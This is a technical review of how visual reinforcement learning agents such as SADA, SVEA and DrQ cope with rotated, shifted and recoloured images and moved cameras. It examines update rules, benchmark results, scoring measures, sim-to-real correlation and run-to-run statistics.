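The encoder, actor and critic may not all train on the same images. Let $o$ be a plain image, meaning one with at most a weak shift, and let $\tilde o$ be a strongly altered copy of it. Let $\bar Q$ be the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the value of the next state.

Naive augmentation replaces every image with an altered copy. The critic's error becomes

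$$\Big(Q(\tilde o_t,a_t)-\big[r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q(\tilde o_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]\Big)^2,$$

and the actor learns to maximise $Q(\tilde o_t,\pi(\tilde o_t))$. Hansen and colleagues identify two problems with this. The target changes with the random alteration of the next image, so the critic has to learn from noisy targets. The critic also trains only on altered images, which makes an already difficult learning problem harder.

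SVEA computes the target from plain images and trains the critic on both kinds:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q(o_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

$$L=\tfrac12\big(Q(o_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(Q(\tilde o_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2.$$

SVEA's actor trains only on plain images, so it can become robust to altered images only through the encoder it shares with the critic. If the encoder learns to produce the same features for plain and altered images, the actor receives familiar input in both cases.

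SADA, the method of Almuzairee and colleagues, keeps SVEA's critic update and changes the actor's. The actor now learns to maximise

$$\tfrac12\,Q(o_t,\pi(o_t))+\tfrac12\,Q(o_t,\pi(\tilde o_t)).$$

In the second term, the actor chooses an action from the altered image, but the critic rates that action from the plain image. The rating should be the same for both images, and the critic can estimate it more accurately from the plain one.

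| Method | Critic in training | Target network | Actor | Critic rating the actor's actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ | plain | plain | plain | plain |
| Naive augmentation | altered | altered | altered | altered |
| SVEA | both | plain | plain | plain |
| SADA | both | plain | both | plain |

### What the 2024 averages compare

Almuzairee and colleagues trained the naive, SVEA and SADA agents on six strong augmentations. Three are geometric (rotation, shift, and rotation followed by a shift), and three are photometric (random convolution, overlay, and both together). Each image gets one of the six at random. Rotations go up to 180 degrees and shifts up to 16 pixels on each axis.

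The table gives mean returns over the six tasks and six levels of each kind. The indented rows are variants of SADA.

| Agent | Geometric levels | Photometric levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SADA | 690 | 658 |
| – naive actor update | 410 | 581 |
| – naive critic update | 358 | 312 |
| – no altered images for the critic | 655 | 432 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| Naive augmentation | 217 | 246 |
| DrQ | 184 | 322 |

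SADA and SVEA differ only in the actor's update, so the gap between their scores measures how much the actor gains from training directly on altered images. The gain is 458 points on the geometric levels and 131 on the photometric ones.

SADA's lead of 506 points over DrQ on the geometric levels is harder to interpret because DrQ never trained on rotations or large shifts. The lead reflects both training on these transformations and a better update rule. Naive augmentation used the same range of alterations as SADA but scored only 33 points more than DrQ, so the training alone achieved little here.

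The naive variants show that both halves of the update rule matter. In the naive actor update, the critic has to rate actions from altered images. In the naive critic update, the target comes from altered images, and performance falls below DrQ's on the photometric levels. As Almuzairee and colleagues describe them, these variants alter every input to the update, which would also remove the plain copies. So they don't show how much of the harm comes from a noisy target and how much from losing plain images.

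### Easy levels, hard levels and the training range

SADA's average falls only slightly between the easy and hard rotation levels, from 765 to 761. It falls more on shifts, from 797 to 698, and most on rotations and shifts together, from 664 to 455.

The range of angles seen in training explains the rotation result well. If the software rotates images by up to 180 degrees in both directions, that range includes every possible angle, so no rotation test can fall outside it. About 43 of the 256 images in a training batch would be rotated without being shifted, or about one for every 8 degrees of the full circle.

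The shift result has two possible explanations. The hard level may go beyond the 16 pixels used in training. Almuzairee and colleagues list the levels by name in the code's documentation, but even there they don't give the hard level's size. The images may also contain less information, since a large shift removes more of the picture than any rotation does. A plot of return against shift size could help distinguish the two. A sudden drop just past 16 pixels would point to the training range as the cause, while a steady decline starting at smaller shifts would suggest lost content.

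A second experiment used only the geometric augmentations. Averaging its published results over the six tasks gives:

| Agent | Rotate easy | Rotate hard | Shift easy | Shift hard | Both easy | Both hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SADA | 768 | 760 | 763 | 680 | 713 | 549 |
| Naive augmentation | 526 | 507 | 513 | 419 | 449 | 323 |
| SVEA | 417 | 254 | 592 | 310 | 281 | 132 |

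SADA and naive augmentation score almost the same on both rotation levels, while SVEA loses 39 percent. All three agents trained on rotations up to 180 degrees, but SVEA used the rotated images to train only its critic and encoder, so the actor evidently needs to be trained on them too. Naive augmentation beats SVEA on five of the six levels, as it did on Meta-World's shift test, even though its update is less stable.

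Adding the photometric augmentations lowers the naive agent's average score under geometric transformations from 456 to 217, but lowers SADA's only from 705 to 690. Much of SADA's advantage over naive augmentation therefore comes from its ability to learn from many kinds of altered images at once.

The published results don't include agents trained on photometric augmentations and tested on geometric levels, or the reverse. Such a test would measure transfer to a new family of transformations. The released code lets users choose training augmentations and test levels separately, so running this test would only require changing the settings.

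### Can a convolutional encoder ignore a rotation?

Almuzairee and colleagues attribute SVEA's weakness to its encoder. They argue that a convolutional network's output can become invariant to photometric changes but not to geometric ones, so SVEA's actor receives unfamiliar features whenever the image rotates.

Brightness changes and geometric changes probably affect a convolutional network differently. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If the filter's weights sum to zero, brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the layer's output unchanged. Shifting the image shifts the output too, and later layers usually have separate weights for each position. Rotation also changes the direction of every edge, so different filters respond.

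This makes invariance harder to learn, but not impossible. A network that averaged each filter's response over the whole image would be nearly invariant to shifts but would lose most information about where things are. Almuzairee and colleagues are more cautious in a figure caption, where they call the output "generally not invariant" to geometric changes.

The main measurement compares the actions an agent chooses for plain and altered copies of the same observation. SVEA's actions vary much more under geometric alterations than under photometric ones, which confirms that its policy isn't robust. But because the comparison uses the actor's output, it doesn't show how much the encoder's features changed. An actor could respond badly to a small change in features or well to a large one.

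They also plotted the encoder's features for Walker Walk using t-SNE, which arranges data points on a flat map so that similar points tend to be neighbours. Features from photometrically altered images largely overlapped with those from training images, while features from geometrically altered images formed separate groups. The distances between groups are unreliable, so the plot is only a rough guide. Both SVEA and SADA generally show this pattern, yet SADA scores 799 on Walker Walk at the hard rotation level, so an agent can evidently act well without an invariant encoder.

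The SADA variant that gives the critic no altered images supports this. Only the critic's error updates the encoder, so this encoder never trained on a strong rotation or shift. The actor still learned to choose good actions from the encoder's features, and the variant averaged 655 on the geometric levels. It scored much lower on the photometric levels, 432, probably because the encoder needs altered images to learn to ignore colours and backgrounds.

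SVEA's scores on shifted images cast doubt on the word "cannot". When trained only on geometric augmentations, it scores 859 on Cup Catch at the hard shift level, compared with 790 for SADA. Much of that 859 is weak evidence about SVEA, because DrQ already scores 676 there. SADA's lower mean may come from a single failed run, because its standard deviation across seeds is 348, about what four runs near 945 and one near 170 would produce.

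Walker Walk at the easy shift level is a better test. DrQ scores 63 there and SVEA 692. Neither actor trained on large shifts, so SVEA's improvement must have come mainly through the encoder, which had become less sensitive to shifts. SVEA falls to 154 at the hard level, so the encoder's invariance is only partial.

### Camera movements that no agent had practised

Park and colleagues' October 2026 test with rotated cameras used a transformation from a family that was new to all nine agents. The test had static and dynamic versions. The camera could move around the robot, move up or down, and roll by up to 27 degrees at the easy level and 72 degrees at the hard level.

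No method kept reliable control. Park and colleagues plot the returns but give no table, so the drops are hard to compare precisely with those in other experiments.

VIGOR credits its settings to the 2020 DMControl Generalization Benchmark, but they come from the Distracting Control Suite. The 2020 benchmark's code includes a modified version of that suite. VIGOR's "easy" difficulty of 0.3 is labeled hard in the original suite's code, and Stone and colleagues' best agents had already lost half their score at 0.2.

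The printed formula for camera distance may contain a misprint and needs checking before anyone repeats the test. It allows distances from $0.5\beta$ to $2.5\beta$ times the usual one, where $\beta$ is the difficulty. At $\beta = 0.3$, the camera would be at 0.15 to 0.75 times its usual distance, always closer than in training, and the robot could look almost seven times its normal size. The original suite's formula gives 0.85 to 1.45 times the usual distance at the same difficulty.

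The robot sometimes leaves the frame entirely, as in Cartpole Swingup, so part of the drop, especially at the hard level, may come from missing information. The experiment also changes angle, roll and distance together, as the original suite's camera test does.

SADA's success does not contradict VIGOR's failure, because SADA was trained on flat rotations at every angle, while VIGOR's agents were trained on none. Almuzairee and colleagues also tested SADA on the Distracting Control Suite. It outperformed the other methods there, but colours and backgrounds changed together with the camera, so it is unclear how much training on flat rotations helps with a moving camera.

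Park and colleagues describe zero-shot robustness to both appearance and geometry as largely unexplored. With the same training, SADA averages 690 on geometric levels and 658 on photometric ones, so their description fits only if tests covered by training don't count as zero-shot. Park and colleagues also class small sideways camera movements as appearance changes, although these movements change where things appear in the image.

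*VIEWPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot-arm study, left new camera views out of one part of training but not another. It used imitation learning on five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. One fixed external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist recorded the demonstrations. The network also learned to estimate the poses of the gripper and the object from separate images, which were taken from many external camera positions and had no actions attached.

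Average success from unseen external cameras rose from 37.4 to 78.4 percent, and success from the worst view rose from 0 to 20 percent. Like SVEA, this method trains the shared visual features on altered views but learns actions only from the original view. The gain is further evidence that training a shared encoder on altered views can make the policy more robust. It would count as extrapolation only if the test cameras lay outside the range of camera positions in the extra images. The wrist camera also helps, because its view doesn't change when the external camera moves.

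### Learning during the test

Test-time adaptation departs further from zero-shot testing. Even if a transformation was absent from training, the agent practises on it before its adapted version is scored.

MoVie, the method of Yang and colleagues, adapts by reducing the prediction error

$$\big\|d(h(o_t),a_t)-h(o_{t+1})\big\|,$$

where $h$ is the encoder and $d$ is the frozen model that predicts the next encoded state. Its added spatial layers have a learning rate 100 times that of the rest of the encoder. MoVie can therefore correct the geometry while hardly changing what the encoder has already learned.

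An earlier method, PAD, also updates its encoder during the test, using a training task that needs no rewards. Hansen and colleagues list it alongside zero-shot methods, while Park and colleagues say it falls outside the zero-shot setting. PAD averages 652 with random colours and 660 with video backgrounds, well below SVEA's best zero-shot scores of 895 and 848. Comparing the two kinds of method therefore gave SVEA no unfair advantage, but if PAD had scored higher, its extra learning might have been the reason.

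An agent's score after adapting to the test environment is much more informative when reported with its score before adapting and the number of test steps it used to adapt. Without these figures, a reader can't tell how robust the agent already was.

### A worked split for rotation

To test whether SADA learns anything about rotation beyond the angles it trains on, a researcher has to leave some angles out of the augmentation, because the usual limit of 180 degrees covers every angle.

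The rotated images also need real scenery in their corners. For Walker Walk, the simulator could render a wider image of 120 by 120 pixels whose central 84 by 84 pixels match the ordinary view. The software would rotate this larger image and then crop it to the central 84 by 84 pixels. The crop's diagonal is $84\sqrt2\approx119$ pixels, so the larger image fills the crop's corners at every angle.

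SADA then trains with rotations of 0 to 20 and 40 to 60 degrees in either direction. It keeps its weak shifts but uses no other strong augmentation. After training, it faces five tests:

| Test images | Distance from the nearest trained angle | What the test measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated 10 or 50 degrees | 0 | performance on covered angles |
| Rotated 25 to 35 degrees | 5 to 10 degrees | interpolation |
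| Rotated 65 to 70 degrees | 5 to 10 degrees | extrapolation |
| Rotated 80 to 90 degrees | 20 to 30 degrees | extrapolation further out |
| Zoomed out, with the robot at 71 to 84 percent of its usual size | no zoom in training | transfer to a new family |

The interpolation test and the nearer extrapolation test are equally far from the trained angles, so distance alone can't explain a difference between their results.

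Two reference agents make the scores easier to interpret. One trains with weak shifts only, and the other also practises all the test transformations. If their returns on a test are $R_\text{weak}$ and $R_\text{full}$, and the agent with skipped angles earns $R_\text{split}$, the share of the possible gain that it achieves is

$$\frac{R_\text{split}-R_\text{weak}}{R_\text{full}-R_\text{weak}}.$$

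In an invented example, the weak, split and full agents earn returns of 150, 820 and 850 on the interpolation test, so the split agent closes 670 points of the 700-point gap between the weak and full agents, or 96 percent. On the nearer extrapolation test they earn 100, 400 and 850, and the split agent closes 40 percent of the gap. On the zoom test they earn 300, 330 and 800, and it closes 6 percent. The split agent would have learned to handle angles between those it trained on and, to some extent, angles just outside them, but almost nothing that carries over to zoom.

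Cup Catch would be a poor task for this experiment if DrQ handled the new rotations and zoom as well as it handles large shifts. The percentage would then have a small denominator, so ordinary variation between training runs could change it a great deal.

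## What a score under transformation shows

SADA averages 690 out of a possible 1,000 on the geometric levels of DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2. Whether that is a good result depends on how the same agents score in the ordinary view, what an agent could score without useful images, and the highest score an agent could still reach with the altered images.

### Four measures and two agents

Suppose an agent averages $R_\text{train}$ in the ordinary view and earns returns $G_1,\dots,G_N$ in $N$ test episodes. Researchers usually report one or more of these measures:

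$$R_\text{test}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i \quad\text{(raw test return)}$$

$$S=\frac{\text{successful episodes}}{N}\quad\text{(success rate)}$$

$$D=R_\text{train}-R_\text{test}\quad\text{(drop)}$$

$$K=\frac{R_\text{test}}{R_\text{train}}\quad\text{(retained fraction)}$$

Grigsby and Qi's generalisation error is $1-K$. The drop and the retained fraction can also use success rates in place of returns.

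Two hypothetical agents perform a standing task in which a figure lying on the ground still earns a return of 150. Agent A earns 900 in the ordinary view and 600 in every test episode. Agent B earns 400 in the ordinary view. In the test, it earns 900 in a fifth of the episodes and 150 in the rest, for a mean of 300. An episode counts as a success if its return is at least 800.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
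| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw test return | 600 | 300 | A |
| Success rate | 0% | 20% | B |
| Drop | 300 | 100 | B |
| Retained fraction | 67% | 75% | B |
| Retained fraction after subtracting 150 from both returns | 60% | 60% | tie |

Raw return or success is normally the better measure for choosing an agent for the altered view. The drop and the retained fraction measure how much performance an agent loses when the view changes, and they favour agents that had little performance to lose. This affects leaderboard rankings. In *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues rank robot-arm policies by the percentage change in their performance, which would put B above A.

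Lyu and colleagues define the gap as the squared difference between test and training returns, so an agent that scores 100 points higher in the test than in training has the same gap as one that scores 100 points lower. They also take states from an ordinary run, change only the background, and measure how much the agent's chosen action changes. This helps with diagnosis, but it leaves out what happens after a wrong action takes the agent into a state it would not normally reach.

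### Floors

On the hardest geometric level, which combines rotations and shifts, DrQ still earns 147 on Walker Stand but only 1 on Finger Spin. The difference comes largely from the reward functions. In the Control Suite's code, a quarter of the standing reward depends on the torso's angle alone, and a horizontal torso earns half of that quarter. A walker that lies flat for a whole episode therefore collects about

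$$1{,}000\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=125.$$

In Finger Spin, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the body spins fast enough and 0 otherwise, so an agent that rarely hits the body scores close to 0.

DrQ's other poor results on Walker Stand are close to the same floor. Almuzairee and colleagues report 161 under hard shifts and 154 on video_hard, so three very different disturbances leave the agent near 150. On Walker Walk, it scores 34, 36 and 36 under the same three disturbances. The floor is lower there because the code divides the standing reward by six when the figure isn't moving forward.

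Floors also distort comparisons between tasks. On the hardest geometric level, SADA scores 652 on Walker Stand and 476 on Finger Spin, a difference of 176 points. Subtracting DrQ's scores as rough floors leaves 505 and 475, a difference of 30.

Random actions give an easy estimate of the floor, but it can be too low because some tasks reward simple behavior that needs no vision. Stone and colleagues' blind agents, whose camera faced backwards, are a better reference because they could learn such behavior.

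### Ceilings

If a shift pushes something important out of the frame, there may be no policy that can match the training return from the remaining pixels. The retained fraction still uses the training return as the best possible test score.

To estimate the real ceiling, researchers can train a separate agent directly on the test distribution, with the same range and sampling rule, and score it on new episodes. If $F$ is the floor and $C$ the ceiling, the score on a common scale is

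$$\frac{R_\text{test}-F}{C-F}.$$

An agent trained this way can still learn badly, so its score is only a lower bound on the score achievable from the images. In Stone and colleagues' camera tests, agents that had trained with moved cameras did little better than agents that had never seen one. Treating the first group's score as the maximum would make the second group look almost perfect. Training several algorithms until they stop improving and taking the best score would give a safer estimate of the maximum.

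Most papers don't report a ceiling, but a strong agent's score can partly stand in for one. SADA, which trained on rotated images, earns 799 on Walker Walk at the hard rotation level, so the ceiling there is at least 799. DrQ earns 133. With a floor of 34, its score on the common scale is at most

$$\frac{133-34}{799-34}\approx13\%.$$

### A low score with another cause

SADA's return on Cheetah Run under easy rotation is 302, by far its lowest on any of the six tasks at that level. The same agents earn even less, 252, in the colour test, so the low return under rotation does not show a particular weakness with rotated images.

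Scores vary too much between training runs to conclude that rotation is easier than colour. But if an agent also scores low without a geometric transformation, geometry may not be the main problem. Dividing each task's easy rotation score by its easy colour score shows this more clearly. The ratio is highest for Cheetah Run, at 1.20, and ranges from 0.94 to 1.06 for the other five tasks.

The choice of training augmentations seems to matter a great deal on this task:

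| Agent on Cheetah Run | Easy rotation | Easy colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SADA, all augmentations | 302 | 252 |
| SADA, geometric augmentations only | 420 | not reported |
| SADA, photometric augmentations only | not reported | 368 |
| DrQ | 89 | 341 |

One explanation is that a million steps are too few to learn both to run and to cope with six kinds of altered image. Cheetah Run is the only one of the six tasks that Almuzairee and colleagues class as medium rather than easy. They report that SADA learns about as quickly as DrQ in the ordinary view when averaged over all six tasks, but it could still be slower on Cheetah Run.

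SADA's training return on Cheetah Run would help to explain its scores under transformation. If the training return were 330, the agent would have kept 92 percent of it under rotation, and the problem would lie in learning to run. If it were 700, the agent would have kept 43 percent and would be sensitive to both rotation and colour.

### KAGE-Bench: moving forward without finishing

*KAGE-Bench*, released in January 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, tests one visual factor at a time. Agents play a platform game in which they see a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and can move left, move right and jump. An episode lasts 500 steps, and an agent succeeds if it travels at least 490 units. A near-perfect run covers about 500 units.

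The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the two settings in each pair differ in a single visual parameter. The theorem described earlier shows that altered images affect the return only through the agent's actions. The same is true of distance and success, because both depend only on the states the agent passes through. The proof assumes a policy without memory, which fits these agents because they take a single image as input.

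The main results use PPO, with ten training runs per pair and 25 million steps per run.

| Visual factor | Pairs | Loss of distance | Success rate, training → test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's appearance | 5 | 2.4% | 0.76 → 0.60 |
| Background | 10 | 30.5% | 0.90 → 0.42 |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 4.0% | 0.81 → 0.56 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 20.8% | 0.82 → 0.16 |
| Image filters | 9 | 11.7% | 0.83 → 0.11 |
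| Platform colour | 1 | 4.0% | 0.86 → 0.32 |

With image filters, the agents still cover most of the distance but rarely finish. In an extreme case, removing all colour reduces the average distance from 499 to 436 and the success rate from 100 to 2 percent. Because the finish line is at 490, a modest loss of distance results in near-total failure. The same agents would have looked much more robust with a finish line at 400, so a success rate should be reported with its threshold.

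Return depends on how often the agent jumps as well as how far it gets. With the game's default settings, crossing the whole course earns about 100 points and each jump subtracts 10. A drop of 500 points could therefore come from 50 needless jumps by an agent that still gets nearly as far.

The game also shows why random actions are a poor baseline. Random play never succeeds, but holding right and jump for the whole episode succeeds 59 percent of the time. The PPO agent succeeds less often than that in all nine filter tests, so misleading images can be worse than no images. However, the blind strategy has a very low return, about −5,000, because it jumps constantly.

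Each reported score is the best that a run reached at any evaluation during training, so the scores are optimistic. The best was chosen separately for each measure, so a run's best distance and best success rate may come from different points in training. The pairs came from a trial sweep with the same PPO agent, so the ranking of factors might change with another algorithm.

None of the factors in *KAGE-Bench* is geometric. The layout pair only changes the platforms from cyan to red, and the closest change to one of shape is drawing the player as a line instead of a circle. The paper leaves geometric and perspective changes to future work, so its scores don't show how agents handle rotated images or moved cameras. Its method of changing one factor and reporting several measures would work just as well for geometric changes.

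### What a good score supports

A high score supports a claim about the tested family of transformations, over the tested range, on the tested tasks. It also depends on how often the test uses each part of that range. Suppose an agent earns 900 when the image is tilted by less than 30 degrees and 100 when the tilt is between 30 and 60. If the test draws angles evenly from 0 to 60 degrees, the mean is 500. If a real camera stays under 30 degrees 90 percent of the time, the expected return is

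$$0.9\times900+0.1\times100=820.$$

A camera stuck at 45 degrees would give 100.

The score also depends on the training setup. In *KAGE-Bench*, agents trained on a black background succeed 1 percent of the time against purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds succeed 65 percent of the time on the same test. For geometric tests, the training setup includes the augmentations.

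Robustness to one change does not guarantee robustness to another. Training with coloured patches over parts of the image improved the PPO agent on seven of the eight hardest *KAGE-Bench* pairs. On the eighth, which changes the platform colour, the agent's success rate fell from 32 to 4 percent.

### From simulated views to physical robots

A physical camera rarely sits exactly where the simulated one did, and *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) reports that even small differences in camera pose can greatly reduce performance. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) tested this on a gear-assembly task, with 20 trials on a real robot in each condition. Moving the camera 2 centimetres sideways cut the success rate of a pose-based PPO policy from 90 to 10 percent, while the paper's own method still succeeded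 90 percent of the time. Both policies worked well before the camera moved, so their ordinary scores did not reveal the PPO policy's sensitivity to camera position. It is less clear whether a simulated camera test would have revealed it.

The most direct evidence that simulated scores might predict performance on real robots comes from Pumacay and colleagues. They tested imitation-learning policies on 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, changing 14 factors, including camera pose. They then rebuilt four of the tasks on a real arm with 3D-printed objects and made similar changes, including moving the front camera to two new spots. Simulated and real results correlated with an $R^2$ of 0.614, so the simulated results account for about 61 percent of the variation in the real ones. However, this figure pools camera changes with changes in colours, lighting, object sizes and other factors, so the relationship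 for cameras alone could be stronger or weaker.

Other simulators predict overall performance well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated picking scores with 752 picking trials from RoboArena, a system for testing policies on physical robots, and finds a correlation of 0.96. *RoboLab* (2026) ranks four policies in the same order as RoboArena, although a random ranking would match one time in 24. The *RoboLab* policies were also highly sensitive to movements of the wrist camera in simulation, but the comparison with RoboArena covers only their general ability and does not test whether this sensitivity also occurs on real robots.

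Results are more mixed when researchers alter the images both in simulation and on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranks five policies in three simulators and on a real robot. For visual changes, the rank correlation with the real robot was 0.7 in one simulator, 0.6 in another and 0.0 in the third, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. These changes covered blur, contrast and lighting, but not camera movement. The figures are rough because swapping two neighbouring policies in a ranking of five can change the correlation by 0.1, and each policy had only five real trials per task and type of change.

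Camera tests are harder to match between simulation and the real world. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) explains that a proper comparison would require physically recreating the scenes, textures and camera positions of its simulated environments. It tried this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both.

Tu and colleagues tested unseen camera views in simulation and on a real robot, and three of their tasks appear in both experiments. The table gives success rates in percent for a baseline trained on one external view and for their method, VIEWPACT.

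| Task | Baseline, simulated | Baseline, real | VIEWPACT, simulated | VIEWPACT, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanging Mug | 60 | 0 | 89 | 70 |
| Open Laptop | 36 | 2.5 | 89 | 80 |
| Place Empty Cup | 17 | 7.5 | 52 | 67.5 |

VIEWPACT did better than the baseline on all three tasks in both simulated and real trials. The simulated scores were poor estimates of the real ones, especially for the baseline, which hung the mug in 60 percent of simulated trials but in none of 40 real ones. The two experiments also used policies trained on different demonstrations, and the real version of VIEWPACT learned from labelled real images as well as simulated ones.

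A direct test for visual reinforcement learning would be to move the camera by the same amounts in simulation and on a robot, and check whether several trained agents rank in the same order in both. Nobody seems to have done this with agents trained on the Control Suite or Meta-World. The Control Suite's walker and cheetah move only in a vertical plane and have no ready physical counterpart, but Meta-World's Sawyer arm is modelled on a real robot.

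## Why results from different benchmarks are hard to compare

On Walker Walk with an easy video background (video_easy), DrQ scores 682 in *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and 390 in a paper by Almuzairee and colleagues. Both papers average five training runs. The table gives DrQ's mean returns on the four tasks where both papers report it, with the 2023 figures under 500,000 steps.

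| Task | video_easy, 500,000 steps | video_easy, 1 million steps | video_hard, 500,000 steps | video_hard, 1 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker Walk | 682 | 390 | 104 | 36 |
| Walker Stand | 873 | 603 | 289 | 154 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 485 | 375 | 138 | 98 |
| Cup Catch | 318 | 523 | 92 | 111 |

The agents trained for half as long score higher on three of the four tasks. The two setups also differ in other ways, so training length may not be the cause. A new method that scored 700 on Walker Walk at video_easy would beat one DrQ baseline by 18 points and the other by 310.

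Gaps of this size could exist on the rotation and shift levels too, where DrQ seems to have only one published set of scores.

### One name for several tests

Almuzairee and colleagues state in their code release that they tested on the 2020 benchmark's modified version of the Distracting Control Suite, not the original. SADA's score and the original suite's 2021 results therefore come from different implementations. The protocols also differ, because the 2021 benchmark trained its agents with the distractions.

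The names of difficulty levels can differ even within one paper. In one appendix, Yuan and colleagues call RL-ViGen's robot-arm levels easy, hard and extreme, and put the moving video backgrounds at extreme. In another, they use easy, medium and hard, and put the videos at hard. Anyone who quotes a "hard" score from this benchmark has to check which set of names it uses.

"Control Suite results on RL-ViGen" can also refer to different sets of tasks. Yuan and colleagues average scores over two tasks with four-legged Unitree robots, while Park and colleagues use six older tasks, with no overlap between the two sets.

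Among tests of geometric robustness, a small sideways camera movement is the hardest to classify consistently. It is geometric under Almuzairee and colleagues' definition, but Yuan and colleagues put camera views in a separate category, and Park and colleagues class it with appearance. Sorting results by these labels would put the same test in three different categories.

### Different agents under one name

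*Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* trains DrQ for 500,000 steps on its easier tasks, such as Walker Walk, and trains DrQ's successor, DrQ-v2, for 1.5 million steps on Cheetah Run and Walker Run. The two algorithms also have different encoders, with 11 layers in DrQ and 4 in DrQ-v2. A difference between the paper's Walker Walk and Cheetah Run scores could therefore come from the task, the learning algorithm, the encoder or the training length.

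Encoder depth might matter especially for geometry. If every layer uses 3 by 3 filters and only the first halves the resolution, a feature in the last layer depends on a patch 15 pixels wide in the four-layer encoder and 43 pixels wide in the eleven-layer one. The deeper encoder can therefore combine information about a foot and a torso before the features reach the actor.

How much a method helps also depends on the agent it is added to. When Park and colleagues added VIGOR to TD-MPC2, the mean return under visual changes rose by 178.5 points, from 599.1 to 777.6. When they added it to DreamerV3, another agent that plans or learns with a model of its environment, the mean rose by 132.5 points, from 635.3 to 767.8.

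Sometimes the base agent looks robust because it barely responds to the image. Yuan and colleagues found that plain DrQ kept some of its performance when the weather changed in a driving simulator. They suggest that its policy had collapsed and was choosing actions in much the same way whatever the image showed. Such a policy is invariant to visual changes, but it would fail on a road where the right action depends on what is in view.

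Action repeat, the number of simulator steps for which an agent holds each action, affects tests with a moving camera. Park and colleagues list a repeat of 2 for SVEA, 1 for DreamerV3 and task-specific values for two other agents. If the camera in the Distracting Control Suite moves at every simulator step, raising the repeat from 2 to 4 doubles the camera's maximum roll across three stacked frames, from about 3 degrees to 6 at the medium level. The same test therefore distorts apparent speed more for an agent with a longer repeat.

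Image size also affects comparisons, because the same shift in pixels covers a larger fraction of a smaller image. In the same experiments, DreamerV3 receives images of 64 by 64 pixels and SVEA receives images of 84 by 84. A 16-pixel shift would move the scene by 25 percent of the frame for DreamerV3 and 19 percent for SVEA.

The choice of tasks can change a ranking without any new experiments. SimGRL, which trains on images blended with photographs, averages 710.2 over the six tasks that Park and colleagues use, and SVEA averages 726.2. On one of those tasks, Cheetah Run, SimGRL scores only 206.1, against 429.1 for SVEA. Leaving out that task reverses the order, with SimGRL averaging 811.0 and SVEA 785.6.

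### The mix of tests can decide the winner

A single robustness score has to combine geometric and photometric results in some proportion. Suppose an agent averages $G$ on the geometric levels and $P$ on the photometric ones, and the geometric levels have weight $w$:

$$\text{score} = wG + (1-w)P.$$

Two of the SADA variants described earlier have opposite strengths. The one that gives the critic no altered images has $G = 655$ and $P = 432$. The one with the naive actor update has $G = 410$ and $P = 581$. They tie when

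$$655w + 432(1-w) = 410w + 581(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{149}{394} \approx 0.38.$$

| Weight of geometric tests | No altered images for the critic | Naive actor update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 544 | 496 |
| 0.38 | 517 | 516 |
| 1/7 | 464 | 557 |

With equal weights, as in DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2, the first variant wins by 48 points. If geometry is one of seven categories, the second wins by about 93 points. The variants are the same in both cases, so the benchmark designer's choice of weights determines which one wins.

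Camera position has a weight of one-seventh in the headline result of Park and colleagues, which is a mean over seven equally weighted kinds of change. On the Control Suite, VIGOR's mean is 777.6, and the runner-up, SRM, which trains on images with random spatial frequencies removed, has a mean of 752.0. If the other scores stayed the same, VIGOR's camera score could fall by $7 \times 25.6 \approx 179$ points before its 25.6-point lead disappeared. The headline result is good evidence of robustness to changes in colours, lights and backgrounds, but almost no evidence of robustness to changes in camera position.

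A different mix would also have produced a different winner in this experiment. SimGRL has the best score on hard background videos, so a paper that tested only those would rank it first. The best method also varies by test in the results of Yuan and colleagues, where SRM does best in driving, PIE-G in indoor navigation and SGQN with moved cameras.

### Training runs are the sample

The number of independent training runs matters much more for comparing two methods than the number of test episodes, which papers often report. Two runs of the same method start from different random weights and collect different data, so one may learn a robust policy while the other does not. Running more test episodes measures those trained agents more precisely, but it doesn't show how another training run would turn out.

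Let $\sigma_\text{run}$ be the standard deviation of the true scores of different runs, and $\sigma_\text{ep}$ the standard deviation of episodes within a run. With $N$ runs and $E$ episodes per run, the standard error of the method's mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\text{run}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\text{ep}^2}{NE}}.$$

If $\sigma_\text{run} = 100$ and $\sigma_\text{ep} = 200$, five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 46 points. Using ten times as many episodes per run reduces it only to 45, while doubling the number of runs reduces it to 32. A researcher who treated the 500 episodes as independent samples would calculate a standard error of 10 and might report a difference due to chance.

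Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reduce each run to one score, its average over the evaluation episodes. They studied five algorithms on a set of 26 Atari games, with 100 runs of each. Published comparisons on these games mostly used 3 or 5 runs, but estimating the median score across games reliably would take roughly 50 to 100 runs.

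Since few laboratories can do that, they recommend two tools that work better with few runs. One is the interquartile mean, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) defines as the mean of the middle 50 percent of runs, pooled across seeds and tasks. A few extreme scores have little effect on it, and it varies less than the median.

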